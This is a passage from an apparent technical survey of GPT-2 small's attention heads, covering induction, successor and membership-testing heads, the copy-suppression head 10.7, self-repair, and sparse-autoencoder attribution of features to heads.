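takes each token's embedding ($W_E$) through the OV circuit to the logits. The column for " Mary" lists how much attending to " Mary" would raise or lower each possible next token. If the head copies, " Mary" itself should be near the top. Wang and colleagues ran a version of this test on the IOI name movers, using only names. Elhage and colleagues proposed a summary for the whole vocabulary, based on the matrix's eigenvalues:

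$$\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\sum_i|\lambda_i|}$$

A positive eigenvalue belongs to a mixture of tokens that raises its own logits, so a value near 1 suggests copying.

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday". Their matrix, $W_U W_O W_V\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$, passes the embeddings through the first MLP before they reach the head. They applied it to eight ordered lists: numerals up to 200, number words up to "twenty", "first" to "tenth", letters, days, months, and the abbreviations of days and months. A head gets "Monday" right if it raises the logit of "Tuesday" more than that of any other day, including "Monday" itself. A head counts as a successor head if it gets more than half of the tokens across the eight lists right.

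This definition is fairly loose. It compares "Tuesday" only with other days, so the head could raise an unrelated word more. Numerals also make up about two thirds of the listed tokens, so a head could qualify even if it can't continue any other kind of list.

Head 9.1 is GPT-2 small's successor head. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* gives it a successor score of 87% on the numerals 1 to 97. Removing it from the circuit for continuing sequences lowers performance by 35% on numerals, 28% on number words and 43% on months. But the model usually doesn't favour the right answer until after MLP 9, which comes later in the same layer, so 9.1 may mostly support a calculation that the MLP performs.

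Gould and colleagues tested a successor head on ordinary text, but in a larger model, Pythia-1.4B. They replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average on 128 random passages from the model's training data. Succession accounted for only 38% of the head's benefit to the model's predictions. The head also helped complete acronyms and predict numbers larger than an earlier one, and 29% of the benefit fitted none of their categories. The head's weights give higher scores to numbers above the successor than to numbers below it. If head 9.1 has the same bias, that may be why it also appears in GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit.

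### The table

The table combines the screening results with the circuits, and grades the evidence for each entry:

- **Pattern**: only an attention score supports the label.
- **Task**: ablating or patching the head changed the model's performance on a task.
- **Text**: researchers also found the behaviour on ordinary text.

| Class | Heads | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 1.0, 2.2, 4.11 | Patching or ablation on IOI or acronyms | Task |
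| Previous-token | 2.5, 2.9, 3.2, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8, 5.6, 6.8 | Previous-token score | Pattern |
| Induction | 5.1, 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9, 7.10 | Patching on IOI or greater-than | Task |
| Induction | 5.0, 7.2 | Induction score | Pattern |
| Membership-testing | 0.1, 0.5, 1.11 | Attention to a token's earlier copy | Text |
| Duplicate-token, disputed | 0.10, 3.0 | Patching on IOI | Task |
| Self-attending | 0.3 | Attention to own position; patching on greater-than | Task |
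| Self-attending | 0.4, 4.7 | Attention to own position | Pattern |
| Same-category | 1.5 | Attention to related words; ablation on sequences | Task |
| Sequence-detecting | 4.4, 7.11 | Ablation on sequences | Task |
| Successor | 9.1 | Successor score; ablation on sequences | Task |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Patching on IOI | Task |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Patching on IOI; copying score | Task |
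| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Patching on IOI | Task; 10.7 also text (next section) |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Ablation and patching on IOI | Task |
| Year or letter mover | 8.8, 8.11, 11.4 | Patching or ablation on greater-than or acronyms | Task |

The table lists 51 heads. The other 93, or 65% of the model's heads, have a brief label at most and no established function. If an attention score alone doesn't count as evidence of a function, the number without one rises to 105.

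Some of the 93 do have brief labels. Yamagiwa and colleagues found which vocabulary words align best with the directions each head writes in. Head 9.4 aligns with personal pronouns, 8.5 with punctuation such as "?" and "!", and 10.6, a backup name mover, with political words. But when they measured what the heads' outputs favoured on web text, they found no clear pattern, since most of the text had nothing to do with those words. Later sections cover SAE-based descriptions of every head and a group of thirty heads that one weight-based analysis identifies as underlying induction.

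Putting each head in one row also hides overlaps. Heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.1 and 10.7 all have top-ten induction scores, but the table lists them under their IOI roles. Yamagiwa and colleagues did the same when they placed 36 heads in classes. Unlike the earlier IOI list, theirs includes 11.3 as a backup name mover and omits 9.0.

### How many induction heads?

In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) counts 16 induction heads and 11 previous-token heads in GPT-2 small. The IOI circuit includes only four induction heads and two previous-token heads. Much of the difference comes from the cutoff used to classify a head, as the scores of Yamagiwa and colleagues show.

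| Minimum score | Induction | Previous-token | Duplicate-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 6 | 2 |

Five heads have induction scores of at least 0.85 and the next scores 0.47, so five is a natural count for induction heads. The other heads attend to the induction target only some of the time. Previous-token scores fall from 0.99 for head 4.11 to 0.53 for the next head and then decline gradually, so any count of previous-token heads above one depends on where the cutoff is set.

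A lower cut-off can still be reasonable, because an attention weight of 0.2 is a lot when there are 200 tokens to choose from. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, therefore divides the attention on the target by what the head would put there if it spread its attention evenly. With $T$ tokens in the context and $k$ of them as targets, this is

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\text{attention to the target}}{1/(T-k)}$$

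Xu counts a head as an induction head if its selectivity is at least 50. In a 200-token sequence with one target, this requires an attention weight of only 0.25. The ten highest-scoring heads in Yamagiwa and colleagues' list would all pass, so a count of 16 is not surprising.

Xu chose the cut-off of 50 because ablating every head above it in a 410-million-parameter model brought induction accuracy to zero. In the billion-parameter Pythia-1B, three heads pass it and account for 94% of the effect of ablation. Six heads have a selectivity of at least 30, and eleven have at least 10. About a quarter of all the heads beat 99% of scores for randomly chosen targets. Xu also ablates the same number of random heads from the same layers, to check whether removing any few heads would do as much damage. The study includes a model with GPT-2 small's architecture but different training data, so that model's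 head numbers don't apply to OpenAI's weights.

Xu found another problem with labelling each head by its highest score. In the larger models, this method labels at least 70% of heads as first-token heads, which hides anything more specific that they do. Xu instead screens for one behaviour at a time and ignores the head's other scores.

### Heads that detect repeated tokens

The membership-testing heads are easier to count. Balogh wrote 100 sentences that repeat a word, such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine", along with versions that had no repeated content word or that used a synonym like "physician" the second time. Four heads (0.1, 0.5, 1.11 and 3.0) attended from the repeated word to its first occurrence at least 51 times as strongly as from a new word to a random earlier position. The next-highest ratio was 2.7, so almost any cut-off gives the same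 four heads.

The behaviour also appears on ordinary text. In 761 Wikipedia passages with nearly 36,000 repeated tokens, the ratios were 49 for head 0.1, 54 for head 0.5, 23 for head 1.11 and 15 for head 3.0. Other heads from the same layers averaged 0.6.

Balogh compares these heads to Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a compact way for a program to remember which items it has seen. It has $m$ bits, all off at first, and each new item switches on $k$ of them. To check an item, the program looks at whether all of that item's bits are on. It never misses an item that it has seen, but as more bits come on, it wrongly recognises more new ones. After $n$ items, the false-positive rate is

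$$p\approx\left(1-e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

To test the comparison, Balogh put between 5 and 180 different tokens in a sequence of 200 and then added tokens that had not appeared. A false positive meant that the head still put more than 0.1 of its attention on earlier tokens.

| Different tokens | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.11 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 62.7% | 100% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 100% |
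| 50 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 180 | 4.0% | 0.7% | 100% | 100% |

Only head 1.11 follows the Bloom filter formula, and the evidence for that is thin. The fit is almost perfect, with $m\approx5$ and $k=0.86$, but three of the five points are already at 100%, which leaves only two informative points to fit two adjustable numbers. A real Bloom filter also can't use 0.86 of a hash function, the rule that picks a bit. Heads 0.1 and 0.5 do much better than the formula allows, since a 64-bit filter holding 180 items would be wrong more than 94% of the time. "Membership-testing" is a more accurate label for all three heads than "Bloom filter".

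These heads differ in how close a match they need. Head 0.5 gives a synonym 1% as much attention as a true repeat, head 0.1 gives it 8% and head 1.11 gives it 29%.

Head 3.0 at first seemed to be the best example of a Bloom filter, but Balogh reclassified it after concluding that it attends to everything earlier in the text. In an earlier version of the experiment, its false positive rate rose with the number of different tokens, as the formula predicts, but the sequences were also getting longer. When Balogh fixed the length, the rate was 100% even with five different tokens.

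That conclusion may go too far, because the comparison heads, including the induction heads 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10, also had false-positive rates of 100%. A head that attends to the first token whenever it finds no match would probably get the same result, because the first token counts as earlier text. Balogh's ranking of duplicate-token heads puts 3.0 in 50th place, but Yamagiwa and colleagues put it second, with a score of 0.66. In another of Balogh's experiments, the false-positive rate of 3.0 fell from 59% for very similar words to zero for less similar ones, which seems inconsistent with a head that attends to everything. The table therefore marks 3.0 as disputed. It also marks 0.10 as disputed, because that head fails the duplicate-token test.

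Balogh's ablations suggest that the four heads do more than detect repeats. Replacing their outputs with averages raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 9% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13% on sentences without one. But replacing them with zeros raised it by 14% on sentences with a repeat and made no clear change on those without. The choice of replacement mattered even more for four induction heads. On sentences with repeats, zeros raised perplexity by 152% and averages by 1.5%.

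### A head that attends to related words

Head 1.5 attends from a word to other words in the same category. It attends from " red" to " blue" and from " cat" to " dog", but not from " red" to another " red" or to "RED". If the text contains no related word, it attends to the first token. This behaviour depends mainly on token identity. Averaging out the position vectors or the attention heads in layer 0 barely affects it, but averaging out the token embeddings or the first MLP has a clear effect.

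The avoidance is odd because a word is more similar to itself than to any other word. The explanation lies in the symmetric part of the head's QK matrix, which by itself reproduces the behaviour. With eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $p_i$, it gives a pair of tokens $x$ and $y$ the score

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,(p_i\cdot x)(p_i\cdot y)$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same, each term is $\lambda_i$ times a square, so a negative eigenvalue can only lower the score. It raises the score when two different tokens are on opposite sides of the corresponding direction. Suppose there are two directions, one with eigenvalue 1 that represents a shared category and one with eigenvalue −1 that distinguishes its members. If " red" is at (1, 1) and " blue" is at (1, −1), the score for " red" with " blue" is $1+1=2$, while the score for " red" with itself is $1-1=0$.

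About half of the eigenvalues in head 1.5 are negative, which is weak evidence on its own because the same would be expected of a random matrix. Changing them gives stronger evidence. Setting the negative eigenvalues to zero raises the head's score for a token paired with itself, and reversing their signs raises it further. Both changes leave the categories intact.

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* shows that head 1.5 can connect items of the same category. In prompts with shuffled numerals and months in the right order, it connected numerals with numerals and months with months. Head 4.4 connected only the months, so it seems to respond to order as well as category. Removing 1.5 from the circuit lowered performance by 28% on numerals and 19% on number words. Removing 4.4 lowered it by 33% on numerals, 34% on number words and 73% on months.

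### Telling a head's class from its QK matrix

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, asked whether the QK matrix reveals a head's class more generally. Any such matrix $M$ is the sum of a symmetric part $M_S$ and an antisymmetric part $M_A$:

$$M_S=\tfrac12(M+M^{\top}),\qquad M_A=\tfrac12(M-M^{\top})$$

The symmetric part scores $x$ attending to $y$ the same as $y$ attending to $x$, and the antisymmetric part gives the two opposite scores. Li measured the antisymmetric share, $\lVert M_A\rVert/\lVert M\rVert$, which is about 0.71 for a random matrix. A second measure is the share of the eigenvalues' total magnitude that comes from those with a positive real part. A high value suggests that the head matches similar things with each other.

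Across the 144 heads, Li found these rank correlations with the screening scores:

| Measure | Previous-token | Duplicate-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric share | +0.47 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| Positive share of eigenvalues | −0.63 | +0.59 | +0.57 |

Neither measure had a significant correlation with copying, which makes sense because copying depends on the OV circuit.

Li preregistered a prediction that induction heads would be strongly antisymmetric, but they turned out to be the opposite. This is probably because an induction head relies on an earlier previous-token head. In the "fork seven blue window" example, the previous-token head has already written "seven" into the residual stream at "blue", so the induction head at the second "seven" only has to match "seven" with "seven", which suits a symmetric matrix. Li also wrote down this explanation before computing the correlations,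 and then checked it. Of all the earlier heads, 4.11 writes in the directions that best match what 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9 look for.

The correlations are too weak to classify individual heads, and 4.11, the clearest previous-token head, fits them poorly. It also ranks in the bottom quarter of the model's heads for asymmetry as measured by the imaginary parts of the eigenvalues. A head in GPT-2 can find the preceding token by matching neighbouring position vectors, which is a nearly symmetric operation. It can't attend to the following token by mistake, because heads attend only to the current and earlier tokens.

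Li also removed each part of the matrix from one head at a time. Summed over all heads, removing the symmetric part did 6.7 times as much damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text as removing the antisymmetric part. But on repeated random tokens, removing the antisymmetric part of head 5.1 alone raised the loss from 0.21 to 1.77. This induction head therefore depends on its antisymmetric part, even though induction heads tend to have a small one. None of Li's measures predicted which heads would depend on their antisymmetric part.

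## Head 10.7 and copy suppression

Head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, makes the right answer less likely on IOI prompts, which is an odd behavior for training to produce. Wang and colleagues noticed that the negative name movers also make the correct next token less likely on repeated random tokens, where induction heads make it more likely.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) explains both results with a single algorithm and tests it on ordinary text. The paper gives the fullest account of any one head in GPT-2 small.

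### What the head does

Take the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with " war". Copy suppression has three steps:

1. The earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared. At " and", they favour " love".
2. Head 10.7 attends from " and" back to " love".
3. It writes a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of " love".

This leaves more probability for " war". With 10.7 ablated, the model continues with " love" instead.

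Head 10.7 suppresses a copied token by the same steps even when that token is correct. On IOI prompts the name movers have already written " Mary", and on repeated random tokens the induction heads have already written the next token, so 10.7 lowers the right answer's logit in both cases. Across several model families, McDougall and colleagues found that heads that suppressed the right answer on one of these tasks strongly tended to do so on the other.

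"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" uses the logit lens to see what the earlier layers predict. The logit lens applies the final LayerNorm and the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. The paper examines the 5% of predictions on OpenWebText that 10.7 affected most, which account for half of the head's total benefit to the loss. In 80% of a sample of these predictions, a token from earlier in the text was among the ten most likely next tokens according to the logit lens, among the two tokens that 10.7 attended to most, and among the ten whose logits 10.7 lowered most. In one passage, "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" continues with " passwords", and the head lowers the logit of a second " Adobe".

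Head 10.7 has a small average effect on the loss. Replacing its direct contribution to the output with its mean raises the loss by 0.010, from about 3.03. Doing the same to its indirect contribution, which reaches the output through later components, raises the loss by only 0.0016. Most of the head's effect is therefore visible in the logits, which makes it easier to study than a head that acts through other components.

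### Evidence from the weights

If the account is right, copy suppression should be visible in the head's weights, without running the model on any text. For the OV circuit, McDougall and colleagues used the same matrix as Gould and colleagues' test for successor heads, $W_U\,W_O W_V\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$. Each diagonal entry measures how attending to a token, such as " love", affects that same token's logit, so these entries should be strongly negative. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative of the 50,257 in its column, and for 98.9% it is in the lowest 5%.

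The result mostly holds on real text too. When the head put more than a tenth of its attention on a token in OpenWebText, 78% of the time that token was among the ten it suppressed most. The exceptions in the vocabulary include many function words, such as " of", " that" and " their". The head also suppresses variants of a token. In 42% of cases the attended token was in the top ten but was not the most suppressed, and in 90% of those the most suppressed token was a variant of it, such as " prison" for " prisons".

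The matching test for the QK circuit uses

$$W_U\,W_Q^{\top}W_K\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Each row stands for a token that the model is predicting, and each column for a token in the text. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the largest entry in a token's row is in the column for that same token. A position that predicts " love" therefore attends most to " love".

Because GPT-2 shares its embedding table, head 10.7 could simply be matching similar tokens, as a duplicate-token head does. To check this, McDougall and colleagues used the output of the first MLP for both the query and the key, so that the test compared two tokens in the text. The median rank of a token's own entry fell from 1st to about 78th. Head 3.0 showed the reverse pattern, with a median rank of 2 in this comparison and about 1,900 when the query was a prediction. This supports the disputed label of 3.0 as a duplicate-token head.

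Both matrices use the first MLP's output because later layers seem to identify tokens by it. When McDougall and colleagues removed the original embedding from the residual stream just after that MLP, the model's loss fell from 3.047 to 3.044.

### How the 76.9% is computed

The weights show what the head could do, but not how much of its actual effect is copy suppression. To measure that, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that deletes everything else the head does.

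Write $r_S$ for the vector that the head carries from an earlier token $S$ to the current position, with the attention weight included. The head's output is the sum of these vectors. The ablation cuts it down in two ways:

- **By source.** It keeps $r_S$ only if $S$ is among the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens rates as most likely to come next. It replaces the others with their averages.
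- **By direction.** Of each vector that remains, it keeps only the part that lowers the logit of $S$ itself. If $\hat u_S$ is the unembedding direction of $S$, scaled to length one, that part is $\min(0,\;r_S\cdot\hat u_S)\,\hat u_S$.

At " and" in the example, the head can still lower the logit for " love" after attending to " love", but it can do almost nothing else.

The score compares the model's predictions before and after, using the KL divergence. For original probabilities $p_i$ and altered ones $q_i$, this is $\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero if nothing has changed. McDougall and colleagues averaged it over OpenWebText, once for this ablation and once for a baseline that replaces the head's whole direct effect with its mean:

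$$\text{effect explained}=1-\frac{\bar D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\bar D_{\text{mean}}}=76.9\%$$

When only copy suppression is kept, the predictions move 23% as far from the original as they do when the head's direct effect is mean-ablated. Restricting only the source tokens scores 95.2% and restricting only the output directions scores 81.1%, so most of the missing effect comes from things the head writes other than suppression of the attended token. The account works best where the head has the most effect, explaining 88.1% in the 1% of predictions that mean ablation changes most.

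The number covers only the head's direct effect on the output, and it depends on the measure. Using the change in loss instead of the KL divergence gives 82% when increases and decreases can cancel, but 45% when they cannot. The gap arises partly because 10.7 harms almost as many predictions as it helps, which is common among heads in the last three layers.

The 76.9% is better compared with other heads' scores than with zero. McDougall and colleagues applied the same ablations to the other heads in layers 9 to 11, in one version also keeping components that raise the attended token's logit. None scored as high as 10.7, but many scored above 50%, so a good part of the 76.9% may reflect how much this kind of ablation leaves intact in any head.

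The most important limit of the ablation is that it uses the head's real attention weights. It shows that when 10.7 attends to a token the earlier layers favour, it suppresses that token, but not that anyone can predict how strongly the head will attend. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain exactly when copy suppression happens or how much.

### What the account leaves out of the query

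"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" also reports a harder test, in which the head's attention to each token was recomputed. The only information kept from the query was how far the residual stream points along that token's unembedding direction. If copy suppression worked exactly as described, this should be nearly enough to reproduce the head's effect. It recovered only 25% of the effect, even though the OV circuit was left unchanged.

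They raised this to 61% by letting the query respond to variants of a token, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and by fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. The scales and offsets add about 100,500 fitted numbers, roughly half as many as the head has weights, so the improved version is closer to a fitted model of the head than to a short description of it. Many of the remaining failures involve capitalised words. In 39 of the 57 worst cases from a sample of 6,000, the head attended most strongly to a capitalised word.

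A similar test gave better results for induction heads in much smaller models. In a replication note within *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer, attention-only models with simple rules. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the increase in loss from ablating a previous-token head. For an induction head, a basic matching rule recovered about 65%, and a rule that also matched longer patterns recovered about 10 percentage points more.

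Head 10.7's query must depend on something besides the unembedding direction, but McDougall and colleagues do not know what it is. On IOI prompts, they split the output of the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 into a component along the unembedding direction of " Mary" and a component perpendicular to it. The perpendicular component did slightly more to direct 10.7's attention to " Mary". It also tends to matter on the same tokens as the unembedding direction, so it is probably an extra signal for copy suppression rather than part of an unrelated function. The explanation of the keys is also incomplete. When the researchers reduced the keys of heavily attended tokens to each token's own embedding, the median loss of attention was 0.09, compared with an average attention of 0.21.

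### Head 11.10 and the tests by other researchers

Head 11.10 is a weaker example of the same behaviour. On IOI prompts, both heads normally attend more to " Mary" than to the first " John", but neither does when its input from the name movers comes from an unrelated prompt. Head 11.10's behaviour also depends on 10.7. Once 10.7 has suppressed a token, the token is no longer a strong prediction, so 11.10 does not suppress it. If 10.7 is missing, 11.10 suppresses the token instead. This relationship accounts for about half of the 0.0016 that 10.7 contributes to the loss through later components.

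On some prompts, head 11.10 has as much effect as 10.7. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model favours the false answer over the true one 96% of the time. Both heads attend to " Google" and lower it, supplying 33% and 37% of the heads' total contribution against the false answer. Ablating both reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised that share to about 50%.

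The heads suppress whatever the model is about to copy, true or false, as the copy-suppression account predicts. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduced most of the results and then changed the prompts to state the true answer first. With these prompts, the model's share of true answers fell below 90% when the heads' attention was multiplied by five, and below 70% when it was multiplied by ten. If the heads targeted falsehoods in particular, strengthening them should not have reduced that share.

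The same study also shows that the heads contribute little to recalling facts. In 62% of the original prompts, the subject contains the true answer, as "Microsoft Word" contains "Microsoft". With ten times the attention, the model gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts, but on only 23% of the others. The strength of the two heads also depended on the kind of answer, which copy suppression does not explain.

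*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also identifies head 10.7, using a different method. It describes SAE features in layer 10 that suppress tokens, and 10.7 contributes most to these features, as measured by their decoder weights.

Larger models seem to rely less on heads of this kind. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppression heads in Llama-2 7B and 13B, but their effects were much weaker than in GPT-2. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 and found heads that were far less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B.

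### Self-repair

Copy suppression also helps explain why ablating the three name movers lowered the IOI logit difference by only 5%. This is an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for the loss of an earlier one. If the name movers no longer write " Mary", the negative heads have no prediction of " Mary" to suppress, so the model loses their push against the right answer along with the name movers' push towards it.

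To measure this, McDougall and colleagues recorded each later component's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, $x_c$, and after it, $y_c$. A component's share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c-x_c}{\sum_i (y_i-x_i)}$$

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39%. Much of the rest comes from backup heads. When a name mover copies a name, the negative heads attend to that name more, while the backup heads attend to it less. McDougall and colleagues also found this pattern in the weights. They took 141 names and ranked them by how strongly a name mover's output for one name would draw a later head's attention to each. The copied name had a median rank of 1 for 10.7 and 11.10, and between 136 and 141 for the backup heads 10.10 and 11.2. It is less clear what the backup heads detect, since removing the unembedding direction from their input barely changed most of them.

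Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found a similar share in GPT-2 XL, which is about twelve times the size of GPT-2 small. They used the OV and QK tests from *Copy Suppression* to identify the model's suppressing heads, then ablated the ten strongest heads that retrieve the right name. The rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost logits. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of this, or a third, and other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51. In the Pythia family, suppression offset about a quarter of the logit difference in the 410-million-parameter model but only 5% in the 12-billion-parameter one, so there was less suppression to weaken when retrieval heads failed.

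On ordinary text the picture is messier. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several models, including GPT-2 small, and found that repair was usually partial and varied a lot from token to token. Some of it involves no response by any head or neuron. Removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, and the final LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that is left. If the divisor goes from $S$ to $S'$, and the head's direct effect on the right token's logit changes by $\Delta_{\text{head}}$, then with all other components fixed

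$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{head}}$$

In an invented example, the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the divisor shrinks by 2%, so $S/S'$ is about 1.02. The logit changes by $0.30-0.51=-0.21$, which means the smaller divisor offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the number as a rough guide. They also found small sets of MLP neurons that behave like 10.7, cancelling part of what a head writes and cancelling less when the head is removed.

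### Why a model might learn this

Copy suppression may correct overconfidence. Raising the probability of a token from 0.98 to 0.99 reduces the loss by only 0.01 if the token is right. If the token is wrong, the increase halves the probability left for all the other tokens, which adds about 0.69 to the loss. Most heads make the model's predictions more certain. Head 10.7 reduces certainty more than any other head, and heads 11.10 and 8.10 also stand out for reducing it.

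McDougall and colleagues also measured calibration, or how closely the model's probabilities match how often its predictions are right. They report that 10.7 reduces overconfidence while most heads increase it. But they also write that removing 10.7 would turn the model from overconfident to underconfident. These statements conflict, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. The entropy results support the first statement.

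Another possibility is that early heads learn to copy too freely, because a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, and that suppression develops later to correct them. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found this order in Pythia models. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model favoured the repeated name on IOI prompts, choosing the right one only 32% of the time. Twenty-one heads pushed it towards the wrong name. The head that lowers the repeated name in the finished model put less than 1% of its attention on that name. Transplanting the corresponding head's final weights into early versions of three models recovered 35% to 68% of the eventual improvement. The parallel with 10.7 is loose, because 10.7 lowers the right name rather than the wrong one.

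In the toy model studied in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), a copy-suppression head cannot read the copying head's output, which complicates the idea that suppression corrects an error. The suppression head still seems to help by slightly adjusting the copying head's effect.

McDougall and colleagues considered a third explanation, GPT-2's shared input and output embedding table, which tends to make the model predict the current token again. Pythia models have separate tables and still contain weaker copy-suppression heads, so sharing is not necessary for copy suppression. Pythia models were also trained without dropout, so at least this part of self-repair can arise without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the reason for the compensation in IOI.

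### What the other 143 heads would cost

According to the 2023 preprint of *Copy Suppression*, three researchers ran the experiments, two others advised, and the work grew out of the summer 2023 round of SERI MATS, a training programme in AI safety research. If each of the three worked full-time for three months, studying the head took nine person-months. At that rate, studying the model's other 143 heads would take about 107 person-years.

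Some other heads would take much less work to describe, because a finished test is quick to run on them. The preprint applies the QK test to every head in GPT-2 medium, and two stand out. Both are among the three heads that push most strongly against the right answer on IOI. But the test only finds more heads of a type that somebody has already worked out, and most heads in GPT-2 small have no such description to test.

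Head 10.7 was also relatively easy to explain, because its effect is mostly direct and both what it attends to and what it writes correspond fairly well to single tokens. McDougall and colleagues found that, of the 108 heads in layers 0 to 8, only 8.10 has more than a small direct effect on the output. To explain the other 107, researchers would have to work out what later layers do with their output, which they could largely ignore for 10.7.

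## Sorting heads by the features they write

McDougall and colleagues spent months on head 10.7, which is too long to spend on every head. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues examined all 144 heads much more quickly in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an SAE on the output of each attention layer, worked out which heads write each feature, and described each head by the features it writes most.

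### Crediting a feature to a head

Each head in a layer computes 64 numbers, $z=\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, which $W_O$ maps into the residual stream. The outputs of all twelve heads add up there in the same coordinates, so each head's contribution cannot be identified from the sum alone.

Kissane and colleagues therefore stopped one step earlier and joined the twelve $z$ vectors end to end. The result also has 768 numbers, but each head keeps its own block of 64. They trained one SAE per layer because a separate SAE for each head would miss features that several heads write together. The SAEs were trained on OpenWebText and have 24,576 features each, except those for layers 5 and 7, which have 49,152 each.

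A feature's direction $d_i$ now consists of twelve slices, one per head. Head $k$'s share of the feature is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

Suppose a layer has only three heads, and the slices of one feature have lengths 6/7, 3/7 and 2/7. (The squares add up to one, because the whole direction has length one.) The lengths add up to 11/7, so the shares are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, or about 55%, 27% and 18%.

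The formula makes features look more spread out across heads than they are. By squared length, the first head would get 73% instead of 55%, and the difference grows when there are many small slices. Neuronpedia gives head 5.0 a 47% share of feature 36,996 in layer 5, and no other head more than 6%. By squared length, head 5.0's share would be about 90%.

Other features are shared between heads. For feature 2,844 of the same layer, Neuronpedia lists 0.33 for head 5.1, 0.17 for 5.5 and 0.15 for 5.0, all of which are induction heads. For one layer 9 feature, it lists between 0.07 and 0.09 for every head. An even split would be 0.083, so no single head is mainly responsible for that feature.

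These shares come from the SAE's weights and don't measure what each head contributes on actual text. Kissane and colleagues use the encoder to measure that. Leaving out biases, feature $i$'s strength before the ReLU is a sum over heads, $\sum_k w_{i,k}\cdot z_k$, where $w_{i,k}$ is head $k$'s slice of the feature's encoder weights. Each $z_k$ is itself a sum over tokens, so the feature's strength can also be traced to particular tokens. For example, a layer 9 feature that makes "17" more likely gets much of its strength from an earlier "16".

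### How good the dictionaries are

| Layer | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
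| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |

The interpretability scores average 80%, but each is based on only 30 randomly chosen features. Layer 8 seems harder to interpret than layer 4, since their intervals don't overlap. Most of the other differences between layers could be due to chance.

Two of the researchers rated the features. They accepted a feature only if they saw a clear pattern in all 20 of its strongest examples and in a random selection of weaker ones. This standard is fairly strict, but they were judging their own SAEs, and the paper doesn't report how often two raters would agree.

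The scores also leave out dead features, which never fired in 100,000 inputs. There could be many of them. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that most features in their own attention SAEs stayed inactive, even after a search for better training settings. SAEs of the same size for MLPs or the residual stream had few dead features when properly set up. One possible reason is that attention outputs fill only a small part of the space available to them, which *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) presents as a problem for SAEs.

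Kissane and colleagues warn that the zero baseline may inflate the loss-recovered scores. They advise other researchers to report the raw losses as well, but their table doesn't include them.

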